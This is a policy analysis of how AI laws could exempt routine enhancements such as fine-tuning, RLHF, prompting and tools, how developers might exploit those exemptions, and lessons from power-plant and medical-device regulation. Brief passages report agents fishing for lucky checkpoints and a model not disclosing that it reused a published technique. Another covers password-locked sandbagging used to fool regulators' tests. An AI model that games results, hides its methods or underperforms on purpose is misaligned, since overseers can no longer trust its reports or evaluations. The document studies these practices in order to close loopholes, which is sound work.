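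The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language modelling has halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, if a technique achieves the same result with 11 percent less compute, it is worth about six weeks of ordinary progress.

The gain can be much larger if "hyperparameter" includes the size of the model and the amount of training data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They concluded that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Their model, Chinchilla, used the same training compute as the earlier Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. It scored 67.5 percent on a broad exam benchmark, more than seven points above Gopher.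 A developer could plausibly call this work a search for better settings, although it changed how the industry trained its models.

AI agents make the search cheaper, and they are starting to choose experiments well. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on eight research problems. Each model designed experiments for a separate, fixed coding agent to run, then interpreted the results. To reach the same score, the best human expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much compute for experiments as the best model, Opus 5.5 (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37). Opus 5.5 also cost about one-thirtieth as much per run. The models' compute advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores show no such acceleration.

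Finding a new method is harder. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, which tests whether an agent can independently match a recent human discovery. The discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a post-training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Two models that had never seen the paper on the technique, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Fable 5's technique produced no improvement. Sol achieved at best 35 percent of the human technique's improvement. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15 percent after adjusting for the slower training of Sol's technique and excluding improvements that didn't come from it.

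Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training also fell short. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published technique without disclosing it, and Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up. Fable 5 didn't match the original result even when given the paper. This is one task, so it can't show how agents would do on AI research in general, but it suggests that both coming up with an idea and carrying it out are still difficult for them.

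Both of the original agents also repeated nearly identical training runs and took advantage of the lucky ones. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that its repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Any hyperparameter search has this problem. If chance typically moves a run's score by one point either way, the best of 20 identical runs will, on average, score almost two points too high. An agent that can run thousands of experiments makes such false gains more likely, so testers should rerun the winning settings before they count the improvement.

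*MLS-Bench*, a set of 140 tasks in improving machine-learning systems, also finds that AI agents are better at engineering-style tuning than at inventing methods. Prime Intellect, an AI company, reports that the agents' winning changes in its own experiments all resembled existing methods. In the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, METR (2026) counted four recent entries credited to AI agents by April. METR warns that such contributions are difficult to compare with human effort, and that people mostly report the successes.

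Hyperparameter search is still routine in the sense that it mostly produces small gains, but an exemption for it now covers the part of AI research that agents do best.

### Retrieval, examples, tools and longer computation

A model can improve a great deal without any change to its weights. Davidson and colleagues found that the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, given a few solved examples in its prompt, beat the 175-billion-parameter version without examples on a group of language tests. The gain was equivalent to a more than 26-fold increase in scale, and it required only a longer input for each question. On two other benchmarks, the gain was only about twofold.

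Asking a model to reason step by step produced a gain of about 9 on several tests and more than 67 on a letter-joining puzzle, but each answer took up to ten times as much compute. Later data showed smaller gains. Models now often reason without being asked, so the same prompt would probably add less today.

Retrieval mostly helps when the answer is in the documents. In one experiment, researchers connected a model to a large database of text and measured how well it predicted the next word. The gain was up to 43 on one collection of text, 8 to 17 on another, and almost nothing on two more. This system needed some fine-tuning before it could use the database, and Toolformer also needed fine-tuning, so an exemption limited to methods that leave the weights unchanged would not cover either. It would cover a company that pastes documents into the prompt.

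Tools can let a model do things it could not do alone. In 2023, researchers connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment and the web, creating a system that could plan and carry out the synthesis of several chemicals from a short instruction. A compute-equivalent gain makes no sense in such a case, because no amount of pretraining would let a model operate laboratory equipment it isn't connected to.

But good tools don't guarantee a large improvement. After measuring the effect of OpenAI's post-training on GPT-4, METR tried to improve the agent further with better prompts, more tools and a second model that chose the best of eight possible actions at each step. The agent's success rate rose from 30 to 38 percent, but the increase was not statistically significant. Two popular agent programs of the time did worse than METR's simplest one. METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to improve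 an agent dramatically once a developer has trained the model well for such work, though it expected substantial improvements remained to be found.

Extra computing power when a model is used can replace a large amount of training. AlphaCode, a programming system from 2022, generated many candidate solutions and submitted the ten most promising. A version with 300 million parameters that generated a million candidates beat a version with 9 billion parameters that generated 1,000, although the larger model had used about 100 times as much training compute. Software that let GPT-3.5 explore and test different solutions helped it score higher than GPT-4 on a programming test, using about 80 times as much compute per problem.

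That cost matters little to someone who needs a single success. A criminal who wants one working piece of malicious software might pay 80 times the price of one answer, even though a business that answers a million questions a day can't multiply its computing bill by 80. Tests at ordinary settings could therefore understate what a model can do for a determined user.

Models still seem weak at one form of in-context adaptation, learning from repeated attempts at a task. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a benchmark in which models repeatedly play a complicated board game, Earthborne Rangers. As of July, Epoch AI saw little evidence that they learned from experience. If that changes, a model could keep improving in use after its developer stopped training it, and an exemption for in-context adaptation would cover all of that improvement.

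The gains from different techniques don't multiply. If fine-tuning has a gain of 5 and extra attempts have a gain of 10, using both probably has a gain of less than 50, because they may help with the same problems. Davidson and colleagues suspected this but had too little data to measure it. A developer's finished product normally combines several of these techniques, so separate estimates would overstate the total gain if the techniques overlap, and could miss abilities that appear only when they are used together.

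### Gains and costs compared

The gains below are compute-equivalent gains unless marked otherwise in the table. They come from models of different sizes and dates, and many come from the benchmark where the technique did best, so they show rough magnitudes rather than a ranking of the techniques.

| Technique | Typical gain | Largest documented gain | Cost | Is "routine" a fair description? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
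| Fine-tuning | About 5 to 20 on the trained task; sometimes none or a loss | More than 67 on hard mathematics | Usually under 1% of pretraining compute; up to 10% | For small adjustments, yes; for distillation or large specialist data sets, no |
| RLHF | Little on most ability benchmarks | Together with fine-tuning, more than 3,900 for following instructions, as rated by people, and more than 130 on truthfulness and summarizing | About 0.3% of pretraining compute, including the fine-tuning | Mostly yes |
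| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | About 3, or 10 with longer thinking | Up to about 100, with longer thinking | Probably under 20% more training compute | No |
| Hyperparameter search | Small on a well-tuned model; 11% in one example | Over 7 points, if model size and data count as settings | Many trial runs, increasingly cheap with agents | For ordinary settings, yes; for model size or large automated searches, no |
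| Retrieval | None to 17 | 43 on one collection of text | Under 3.3% of pretraining compute, or none if the documents go in the prompt | Usually yes |
| Examples and step-by-step prompts | About 2 to 9 | More than 67 on a letter-joining puzzle, from step-by-step reasoning | No training; up to about 50 times the compute per answer | Yes |
| Tools and agent software | From no clear gain to more than 20 | Tasks that the model alone cannot do | Little or no training; up to about 80 times the compute per problem | For a calculator, yes; for laboratory equipment or hacking tools, no |
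| Longer thinking and more attempts | About 3 from longer thinking | More than 100 from 1,000 times as many attempts | No extra training; compute rises with every use | At ordinary settings, yes; at extreme settings, no |

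## How could the exemptions become loopholes, and how can they be closed?

An exemption becomes a loophole when a developer can use it to make the kind of capability increase the legislature wanted to control. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, call such conduct "avoision", because it falls between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. The company saves money by following the wording of the law while defeating its purpose. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the EU AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, which gives companies a reason to avoid the rules. Fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of global revenue give them an even stronger reason not to break the rules openly.

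Yew and colleagues found little documented avoision of the AI Act, which was still new, so they argue mostly from older cases in other fields. Any estimate of how likely a loophole is must therefore be partly guesswork. The most likely loopholes are probably those that rely on practices developers would adopt for commercial reasons anyway.

### Fine-tuning an old model instead of training a new one

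*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, by Pistillo and Villalobos, describes a developer whose existing model is below a compute threshold. Training a better model from scratch would exceed the threshold, so the developer fine-tunes the existing model on general-purpose data instead. The fine-tuned model may be just as capable as one trained from scratch.

President Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110, which is no longer in force, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations but didn't specify whether fine-tuning counted. California's vetoed SB 1047 would apparently not have covered this model either, because it counted fine-tuning only if the original model was already above the threshold. SB 53 closes this gap by counting operations cumulatively.

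An enhancement rule that exempts fine-tuning would reopen the loophole. If a fine-tuned model and a newly pretrained one both scored 15 points above the old model, the developer would need approval only for the pretrained one. This loophole is very likely to matter because the developer doesn't have to disguise anything to use it.

Model expansion could widen the exemption further. A developer adds untrained weights to a trained model and then trains the larger model. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this can save 20 to 76 percent of the compute. In one experiment they cite, training the small starting model took only 1 percent of the total compute. If a law defined fine-tuning as any further training of an existing model, the other 99 percent would count as fine-tuning.

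The obvious fix is a limit on size. Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning towards the threshold once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute, in one run or several. They don't want to count every small run, because at the end of 2024 the model-sharing site Hugging Face already listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. They derive the limit from a formula in which loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power of −0.15. A 2 percent fall in loss is about the smallest that they could distinguish from chance, and it requires this much more compute:

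0.98^(−1/0.15) − 1 = 0.144, or 14.4 percent

This is the smallest amount of extra general training that produces a detectable improvement, but a drafter needs to know how much a developer could gain while staying under the limit. A developer could gain a great deal, since specialist fine-tuning with about 10 percent of the original compute has produced some of the largest gains on record. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge in a footnote that one method greatly improved a model with between 0.1 and 1 percent of the original compute.

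A percentage limit also allows a lot of extra training for very large models. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, 15 percent is 1.5 × 10^25, which is more than the total that puts a model in the EU's strictest class. A limit of 1 percent would be safer and still exempt most ordinary fine-tuning.

A size limit requires someone to count the operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that compute rules in three jurisdictions relied on developers' own figures, with no independent way to check for circumvention through fine-tuning or distillation. SB 27 also lets each developer choose how to measure its operations, and Lifland and colleagues warn that a developer could pick the method and the assignment of chips that make its research share look smallest. A clause with a compute limit should therefore specify how to count operations.

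### Splitting one large change into many small ones

Suppose an increase of five points requires approval, and a developer whose model scores 50 releases six updates of four points each. A rule that compares each version only with the previous one would never require approval, even though the model gains 24 points in total. In the table, bold marks the increases that would require approval.

| Update | Score | Gain over the previous version | Gain over the original | Gain over the last examined version |
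|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 58 | 4 | **8** | **8** |
| 3 | 62 | 4 | **12** | 4 |
| 4 | 66 | 4 | **16** | **8** |
| 5 | 70 | 4 | **20** | 4 |
| 6 | 74 | 4 | **24** | **8** |

Many developers will split their improvements like this without thinking about the law, because they already release new versions every few weeks. Counting improvements cumulatively solves the problem. Keeping the baseline at the original model leads to five examinations, while moving it up after each examination leads to three and misses very little.

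Cumulative counting also makes the increase easier to prove. If the standard error of a comparison is 2.5 points, a four-point gain could easily be luck, but a 24-point gain is almost ten standard errors. The main drawback is that the developer has to keep the old version working. Slow, harmless progress will also cross the threshold eventually, so a developer that spends three years making small corrections may need approval for the last of them.

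A developer could try to restart the count by renaming the model or hiring a contractor to do the work. The European Commission's idea of a single model lifecycle is useful here because, as Orrick notes, it also covers work others do on the original provider's behalf. An enhancement rule could group versions in the same way, so they all share one baseline.

The drafter should also require developers to add together gains from exempt and non-exempt techniques. Otherwise, a developer could alternate between the two, gaining four points from exempt fine-tuning and then four from new pretraining, and report only the second four.

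### Giving a large project the name of an exempt technique

Suppose a developer trains a model with reinforcement learning for three months. In 95 percent of the tasks, a program checks the model's mathematics or code, and in the other 5 percent, people choose the better of two replies. The developer calls the whole run reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and a court might agree if the law doesn't define the term. This loophole is likely because part of the training does use human feedback.

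Most of that run would be excluded if the definition covered only training in which every reward comes from people's ratings, or from a model that predicts those ratings. But a company could pay chemists to rate its model's instructions for making toxic compounds. All the feedback would be human, and the model would still get better at dangerous chemistry. The definition therefore also needs to specify the training's purpose, such as making answers clearer, more courteous or safer.

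Purpose is hard to prove, and a company's lawyers can write a memo claiming an acceptable purpose for any project. Datalawgy's *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* describes how the EU proposes to handle a similar problem. Under the proposal, a provider can't escape the high-risk rules by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its examples and general marketing promote those uses. For a training run, the best evidence of purpose is the list of tasks and how the developer scored them. If 95 percent of the tasks were programming problems, the developer couldn't credibly claim that the run was meant to make the model more polite.

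Automated research could similarly pass as hyperparameter search. An AI agent might run 5,000 experiments on its successor and rewrite the training code in half of them. The developer could describe all of them as a search for better settings, though that description might be accurate only for the half that left the code unchanged. A narrower exemption would cover only changes to numerical settings that the developer lists in advance, and only if the code, data and model size stay the same.

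That definition would exclude some innocent work from the exemption, such as a student's comparison of two versions of a training program. A law that applies only to large developers avoids this problem. Excluding every search that a computer directs would be a mistake, because ordinary software has for many years chosen which settings to try next.

### Distillation from a stronger model

Distillation is probably the most valuable of these loopholes. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that a small model can inherit the abilities of a large one through distillation, so it can be more capable than the size of its own training run would suggest. Developers would use distillation even without a legal reason, because small models are cheap to run.

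In the "incognito" version that Pistillo and Villalobos describe, a developer trains a very capable model, never releases it, and uses its answers to train a smaller model for sale. The illustrative clause applies only to releases, so the large model needs no approval. Training the small model is fine-tuning, which the clause exempts. How well this works would depend on whether the regulator checks models used only internally.

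One proposed fix would subject a distilled model to the law whenever its teacher model is above the compute threshold, whatever the distilled model's own size. The other would set the threshold for distilled models at a tenth of the usual one, which would have meant 10^25 operations under the US order and 10^24 in the EU.

The tenfold figure is rough. One source for it shows distilled models matching others with 60 percent less compute, a saving of only 2.5 times, and another reports a saving of 50 times. The figure also rests partly on some students being about a tenth the size of their teachers, which is not a direct measure of compute saved. In one experiment, a related technique called kickstarting, in which the student may go on to surpass its teacher, needed about a tenth as many training steps.

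It is better to base the rule on the teacher model, because that needs no estimate of the saving. An enhancement rule could deny the fine-tuning exemption to any model trained on the outputs of a more capable one. But the internet now contains a lot of text written by chatbots, and a developer could train on some of it by accident, so the exclusion should apply only to outputs that the developer collects for training. Even then, a start-up that buys answers from a commercial model may not know whether that model is more capable than its own, so it would need a published list of scores.

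### Moving capability from the weights to prompts, tools and inference

A rule that applies only to named techniques encourages companies to find others. Yew and colleagues recall that when the EU began regulating genetically modified organisms, seed producers used nuclear radiation and chemicals to create crops with similar qualities that were not legally "genetically modified". A rule that instead lists exemptions automatically covers new techniques, but a developer can still avoid it by switching to an exempt technique.

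Yew and colleagues give an example from the AI Act, under which a company that uses someone else's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties if it substantially modifies the system. The company might change the system's behaviour through prompts, which they call prompt-tuning, instead of fine-tuning it. Even if the effect were the same, the company could argue that it had not really changed the system. This argument looks fairly weak, because the Act's definition of substantial modification depends on compliance and purpose and doesn't mention weights. But an enhancement rule that exempts in-context adaptation would exempt the change outright.

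The term "prompt-tuning" could create another loophole because engineers also use it for a method that trains a short sequence of numbers and places it in front of every input. This method leaves the model's weights unchanged but still involves training. An exemption for in-context adaptation should therefore cover only material that a person could read.

Tools and inference (the computing a model does when it answers a request) allow larger changes. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the compute rules of the EU AI Act, the revoked US order and the UK's emerging code of practice, and found that none of them attaches a duty to inference. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal inference compute per request can replace about 99 percent of a model's training compute. The gains usually level off after that, except in mathematics and programming.

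One proposal would convert the extra inference into training compute. By its measure, a model trained with 10^24 operations normally uses about 10^11 for each request. If the developer offers the model at 10^14 per request, the proposal would treat it as if it had taken 10^26 operations to train. One problem is that customers can choose a different setting for every request, so the same model could be above the threshold for some requests and below it for others. The proposal also acknowledges that enforcement could be difficult, particularly for mathematics and programming, where many smaller models could qualify.

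*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) also expects serious problems with adding inference to the total. It suggests a lower threshold, such as 10^24 operations, for models post-trained to benefit from a lot of inference. Under that rule, reinforcement learning would be a reason to regulate a model more strictly, whereas many exemption lists would make it a reason to exempt the model.

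A rule based on test results can close the loophole more simply, by requiring tests with the best tools and the most inference that the developer offers. The rule must also cover changes after release, or a developer could get a model approved without tools and add them a week later. According to Yew and colleagues, Chrysler used a similar tactic when it imported a vehicle as a passenger car to get a tax break, then removed the rear seats so that it counted as a light truck under easier environmental rules.

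Testing at the highest settings is expensive, and retesting after every change would cost even more. A reasonable compromise is to measure capability using only the tools and settings that the developer supplies. A lawyer who pastes a contract into a chatbot would then have no obligations under the rule.

### Choosing the tests, or failing them on purpose

If a law lets developers choose the benchmarks, they can pick ones on which their new model has barely improved. Yew and colleagues call this benchmark shopping. Developers already choose which scores to announce, so they could easily do this, and it would be hard to prove.

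Developers could also exploit the choice of test conditions. Better test software can raise a model's score, so a developer could hide part of a capability increase by using it only on the old model. A clause can prevent this by requiring the same conditions for both models and by having the regulator choose the benchmarks after the developer has finished training.

A developer could also make its model underperform on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. This would ordinarily hurt sales, because customers look at the same scores. But Yew and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 and Claude to perform at particular levels on a benchmark when the prompt contained a password. A company could use that method to lower its model's scores in the regulator's tests while selling the model at full strength. Yew and colleagues compare this to the "defeat devices"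 that Volkswagen installed in cars to reduce emissions during tests.

Hidden sandbagging is probably the least likely way to exploit the exemptions, because it requires a conspiracy and leaves evidence in the training records. It is also closer to fraud than to a loophole, but the law should explicitly prohibit it so that a prosecutor doesn't have to argue about whether a low score was a false statement.

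Some developers will stop at 4.9 points. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that most risks vary continuously while thresholds set discrete boundaries, so there will always be models just below a threshold. With cumulative counting, a developer that stops at 4.9 points has complied with the law, and its next small improvement will require approval.

### A general override and the loss of certainty

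Closing loopholes one at a time leaves the ones that nobody has thought of. Two kinds of general clause could deal with those.

The simpler kind ends an exemption when the capability gain is large. With a threshold of five points, for example, the law could exempt routine techniques only up to a total increase of ten points, in effect giving them a higher threshold. A nine-point gain from fine-tuning would need no approval, but a 12-point gain would, whatever the technique.

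The other kind is an anti-avoidance clause, which many tax laws also contain. It might remove the exemption whenever a developer chose a technique mainly to avoid the rule. Such a clause would cover schemes that drafters could not foresee, but applying it would require establishing the developer's motive. If a company distilled a model both to halve its computing bill and to avoid an approval, a court would have to decide which reason was the main one. Yew and colleagues add that loopholes sometimes produce useful innovation, and an anti-avoidance clause could discourage companies from trying cheaper methods.

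Critics can reply that a broad override removes the certainty exemptions are meant to provide. When the European Commission published its guidelines on general-purpose models, its vice-president Henna Virkkunen described legal certainty as a way to help companies "innovate with confidence", according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. A bank that fine-tunes a model on loan documents knows in advance that it is fine-tuning, but not whether the model will gain nine points or 12. If the exemption depends on the result, the bank has to run the tests that the exemption was supposed to spare it.

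This is a strong objection to an override that applies to everyone, but it is much weaker for the largest developers, who already test their models before release and so will know the size of the increase. The best answer is therefore to give small developers a fixed exemption that no override can remove, and to apply the ten-point limit only to large ones. A fixed number also creates less uncertainty than a clause about motive.

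A law can also combine a fixed number with a general test. Technology's Legal Edge explains that the EU's one-third threshold for companies that modify someone else's model only creates a presumption, and the Commission judges case by case whether a change is significant. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* favours a combination. General criteria fit a law's purpose better and need fewer updates, but they leave people less sure whether the law applies to them.

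The definition of a large developer can also become a loophole. Lifland and colleagues point out that SB 27's $1 billion test counts only spending on models above 10^25 operations, so a company might escape it by doing more of its research on smaller models. SB 53 uses annual revenue instead, which is harder to shift in this way.

Any fixed number will also need updating. LawAI's *Comments on the Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* recommends a statement of the law's purpose, periodic reviews, and an agency with the information and expertise to make changes. Frequent updates would bring back some of the uncertainty, which the agency could reduce by announcing each change several months ahead and never applying it to models already on sale.

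### A revised clause

With these fixes, the illustrative clause might look like this. The numbers are examples, and the wording still comes from no law or bill.

> A developer needs the regulator's approval to release a model, or to change a released model or the tools and computing power it supplies with the model, if the result scores five points or more above the baseline on benchmarks that the regulator chooses. The baseline is the last version that the regulator examined or, if there is none, the version on sale when this law took effect. All versions of a model share one baseline, whatever their names. The developer does not need approval if the whole increase results from exempt techniques and all training since the baseline used less than 1 percent of the original training compute. For a large developer, the increase must also be below ten points. The exempt techniques are fine-tuning,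 except on outputs collected from a more capable model; reinforcement learning in which every reward reflects people's ratings of clarity, courtesy or safety; a search over numerical settings listed in advance, with the code, data and model size unchanged; and readable documents, examples or instructions in the model's input. Work that another person does on the developer's behalf counts as the developer's own. The developer must test the new version and the baseline under the same conditions, with the best tools and settings it offers, and may not cause a model to perform worse in a test than in use.

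The table compares this version with the original clause, assuming the original sets a five-point threshold, uses the previous release as its baseline and exempts the four usual techniques without defining them.

| Case | Original clause | Revised clause |
|---|---|---|
| Six updates of four points from new pretraining | No approval | Approval for the second, fourth and sixth |
| Six updates of four points from a large developer's light fine-tuning | No approval | Approval for the third and sixth |
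| A 12-point gain from automatically checked tasks, described as RLHF | No approval if the label stands | Approval |
| A nine-point gain from training on an unreleased model's answers | No approval | Approval |
| A seven-point gain from new agent software around the same model | No approval, because the developer releases no new model | Approval |
| A hospital's 15-point gain from light fine-tuning on X-rays | No approval | No approval, because the hospital is not a large developer |

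The revised clause is several times as long as the original, so a small company might need a lawyer to find out that it is exempt. The clause could solve this by beginning with a short statement that light fine-tuning and prompting need no approval.

A gap remains when a small developer works for itself. A start-up with little revenue could fine-tune a downloaded model on hacking exercises, use less than 1 percent of the original compute, and gain 20 points without needing approval. A drafter could close this gap by removing the exemption for training on a few named hazards, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. The start-up would know from its own training data whether that exception applied, without running any tests.

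## How do other regulators separate routine changes from changes that need approval?

For decades, American regulators of power plants, medical devices and aircraft have separated routine changes from those that need approval. The Clean Air Act's exemption for routine maintenance is the closest match to an AI exemption list. It exempts a named category of work, and has led to repeated court disputes over what that category includes. The rules for devices and aircraft mostly depend on how a change affects safety.

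### Routine maintenance at power plants

The Clean Air Act sets stricter rules for new plants than for existing ones. An existing plant comes under the stricter rules when it undergoes a "modification", which the Act defines as any physical change, or change in the method of operation, that increases its emissions. The owner must then go through New Source Review, a permit process that normally requires modern pollution controls.

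Taken literally, this definition covers very small jobs. Even replacing leaky pipes would count if the plant then polluted more, an example given in the Seventh Circuit's *Wisconsin Elec. Power Co. v. Reilly* (1990). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) therefore exempted "routine" maintenance, repair and replacement. Someone drafting an AI rule might exempt a student's hyperparameter search for much the same reason.

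The case concerned Wisconsin Electric's Port Washington plant, whose five coal-fired units dated from 1935 to 1950. Cracked steam drums had forced the company to run two units at reduced pressure and shut down another. The company planned to replace drums, air heaters and other large parts so the plant could run until 2010, past the scheduled retirement dates of 1992 and 1999. EPA put the cost at more than $80 million.

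EPA's *Applicability of Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) and New Source Performance Standards* (1988) sets out the test EPA applied to decide whether work was routine. EPA makes a "common-sense finding" by weighing the work's nature, extent, purpose, frequency and cost, and any other relevant factors. It concluded that the project was a "substantial and non-routine renewal", and the court agreed. The court warned that excusing such work would open "vistas of indefinite immunity", because an owner could keep an old plant running forever by replacing its parts.

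These five factors would probably sort AI training better than a list of techniques does. A hospital that spends a weekend fine-tuning a model on X-rays is making a small, cheap change of a common kind. A three-month reinforcement learning run that costs $50 million and aims to make a model much better at hacking would not be routine in extent, purpose or cost, whatever the developer called it. Frequency is a poor guide for AI, though. If every large developer made such a run each month, the runs would start to look routine just when progress was fastest. A test with five factors and no fixed weights also leaves a company unsure whether a change is routine until an agency or a court decides.

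### Measuring the increase at Port Washington

A modification also requires an increase in emissions. This part of the case was harder, even though all sides agreed to measure emissions in tons of pollutant. EPA had compared the plant's past emissions with what it could emit if it ran all the time after the renovation. The court rejected the assumption of constant operation for like-for-like replacements and told the agency to take past operations into account.

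Wisconsin Electric then wanted EPA to assume that the plant would run exactly as it had just before the work. EPA replied that this method would never show an increase, and so would exempt every like-for-like replacement. EPA instead assumed that the plant would run at 42 percent of full capacity, a level it had last reached in 1978 and 1979, and compared this with a baseline from 1983 and 1984, when it ran at a little under 30 percent.

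Suppose a unit emits one ton of a pollutant per hour and has been running 30 percent of the time, which comes to 2,628 tons a year. If it runs the same amount after the renovation, as the company assumes, its annual emissions don't increase. If it runs 42 percent of the time, they rise by 40 percent, and if it runs all year, they rise by 233 percent. In this example, the assumed running time affects the calculated increase more than anything an engineer could measure in the chimney.

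In the end the company needed a permit for nitrogen oxides but not for sulphur dioxide or the other pollutants. Its emissions estimates assumed cleaner fuel and better controls than state rules required, so EPA insisted that both be made legally enforceable.

AI testers face a similar choice between testing a model at ordinary settings and testing it with its best tools and longest thinking time. EPA's compromise relied on the plant's operating record. A new model has no such record, so the estimate based on potential use is safer for AI than it was for a power plant. EPA's insistence on binding promises applies more directly to AI. If a developer wants a lower estimate because it plans to limit its model's tools, the limit should be a condition of the approval.

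### The 20 percent rule

In 2003 EPA tried to replace the five-factor test with a cost threshold. Under its Equipment Replacement Provision, an owner could replace a part with an identical or equivalent one without review if the new part cost no more than 20 percent of the whole unit's replacement value. The replacement also had to leave the unit's basic design unchanged and keep the unit within its legal emission limits. If a unit would cost $500 million to replace, its owner could spend up to $100 million on a part without review, even if annual emissions rose sharply as a result.

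The D.C. Circuit's *State of New York v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006) struck down the rule before it took effect. The court relied on the word "any" in the Act's phrase "any physical change". EPA admitted that replacing equipment is a physical change in the ordinary sense, so the court held that the agency could not exempt a replacement that increased emissions. The only possible exception was for trivial increases, and EPA had not argued that the increases under its rule would be trivial. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal, according to eNewsUSA's *Supreme Court Denies Hearing Air Equipment Replacement Case* (2007).

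The rule failed because the agency, rather than Congress, wrote the exemption. Congress had defined a modification by its effect on emissions, and the agency added an exemption based on cost. An AI law could have the same problem if it covered "any" increase in capability above five points and left a regulator to exempt fine-tuning later. A developer's critics could sue, and they would have a good case. American agencies also have less room to interpret statutes now than EPA had, because in 2024 the Supreme Court abandoned the doctrine of deference that the D.C. Circuit applied in this case. The legislature can largely avoid this risk by putting the exemptions in the statute.

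A cost limit, like a limit on training compute, measures what the owner puts in, so it can exempt a cheap part that lets a broken unit run again at full power. The conditions listed in the D.C. Circuit's opinion also don't include a requirement to add successive replacements together, so an owner might have renewed most of a unit in five steps of 19 percent each.

### Evidence that plants used the exemption to avoid controls

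Enforcement cases are the best evidence, and they suggest that some owners stretched the exemption a long way. In *United States v. Ohio Edison*, filed in 1999, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Ohio ruled in 2003, after a trial, that 11 projects at the company's Sammis plant had needed permits that Ohio Edison never obtained. Wisconsin Electric later settled a wider case with the government. EPA reported a civil penalty of $3.2 million and described the settlement as one of a series meant to bring the coal-fired power industry into full compliance.

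These cases don't show how common the practice was, because the government chose which plants to pursue and companies often settle before a court rules. Some owners may also have believed that their work was exempt. Project Finance's *When Power Plant Repairs Go Too Far*, a law-firm note from the time of the 2003 rule, says that nobody had ever clearly defined "routine maintenance, repair, and replacement". The Port Washington plan is still good evidence of the incentive, because the company was prepared to spend more than $80 million to keep units running for up to 75 years and went to court to avoid the rules for new units.

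Courts and companies also disagreed about what "routine" should be measured against. Jaffe (2012) sees the main question in a case about reheaters, large boiler parts, at a Louisiana plant as whether work must be routine for the particular unit or only for the industry. If 600 boilers each need a new reheater once in 30 years, the industry replaces 20 a year, even though each boiler rarely needs one. EPA won the ruling, though Jaffe did not find the court's reasoning completely convincing. The National Academies' *Appendix D* adds that the frequency and cost of common repairs vary by industry.

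An AI law that exempts "routine" fine-tuning would raise the same question. Fine-tuning is routine for the industry, but a particular company may never have done a fine-tuning run that uses a tenth of the original training compute. A law that uses the word should say whether a change must be routine for the industry or for the company making it.

Slow enforcement is the part of this system that suits AI least. Under the settlement, Wisconsin Electric had until 2004, 14 years after the court's decision, to shut down the Port Washington units or control their emissions. Fitting a filter to a power plant after 14 years still makes the air cleaner from then on. An AI model would by then have been obsolete for more than a decade, and if the developer had released its weights, nobody could have recalled them.

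### Software changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has two tests for whether a change to a device needs a new submission, depending on how the device first reached the market. Most moderate-risk devices go through 510(k), which requires the maker to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains that such a device needs a new submission if a change "could significantly affect" its safety or effectiveness, or if its intended use changes in a major way. The test is stricter for high-risk devices, which need full premarket approval, and any change that affects safety or effectiveness generally requires a supplement. The maker records smaller changes in its own files.

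This would be a heavy burden for AI software that its maker retrains every few months. Since December 2022 the law has therefore allowed a predetermined change control plan, which FDA reviews together with the device. The plan has three parts:

1. A description of each planned change.
2. A protocol for making and testing the changes, including the results that a new version must achieve.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks.

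The maker can release a change without asking FDA again if the change is in the plan and passes the tests. FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts.

One of FDA's hypothetical examples is software that monitors intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. The maker plans to retrain the model to give fewer false alarms while detecting almost as many real emergencies as before. A retrained version that meets both targets can go straight into use. In a second scenario, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, which nobody had planned. The maker wants to advertise this ability, so it needs a new submission.

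FDA is just as strict about how a planned change is carried out. In another example, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains it for a group of patients named in the plan, but has to check the results against a different reference standard from the one it had promised. The maker needs a new submission even though the plan covered the retraining. A maker that departs from its plan risks seizure of the device or a court injunction.

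The plan also prevents slow decline. In the alarm example, the maker has to compare a retrained version with the original device, so small losses can't add up unnoticed. Small gains can add up that way under an AI rule that looks only at the previous release. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4*, a company claiming that its new device is equivalent to an existing one must likewise compare it with the version that FDA cleared or approved, before any changes under the plan. This is close to the "last examined version" baseline for AI models.

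Change control plans would work well for narrow, repeated updates to AI models. A developer could ask a regulator to approve monthly training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, provided that each new version's hacking score stays within two points of the last examined version's. Safety fixes would then reach customers quickly, and the regulator would have approved the tests before seeing any results. The EU's exemption for continuous learning in high-risk systems is based on a similar idea.

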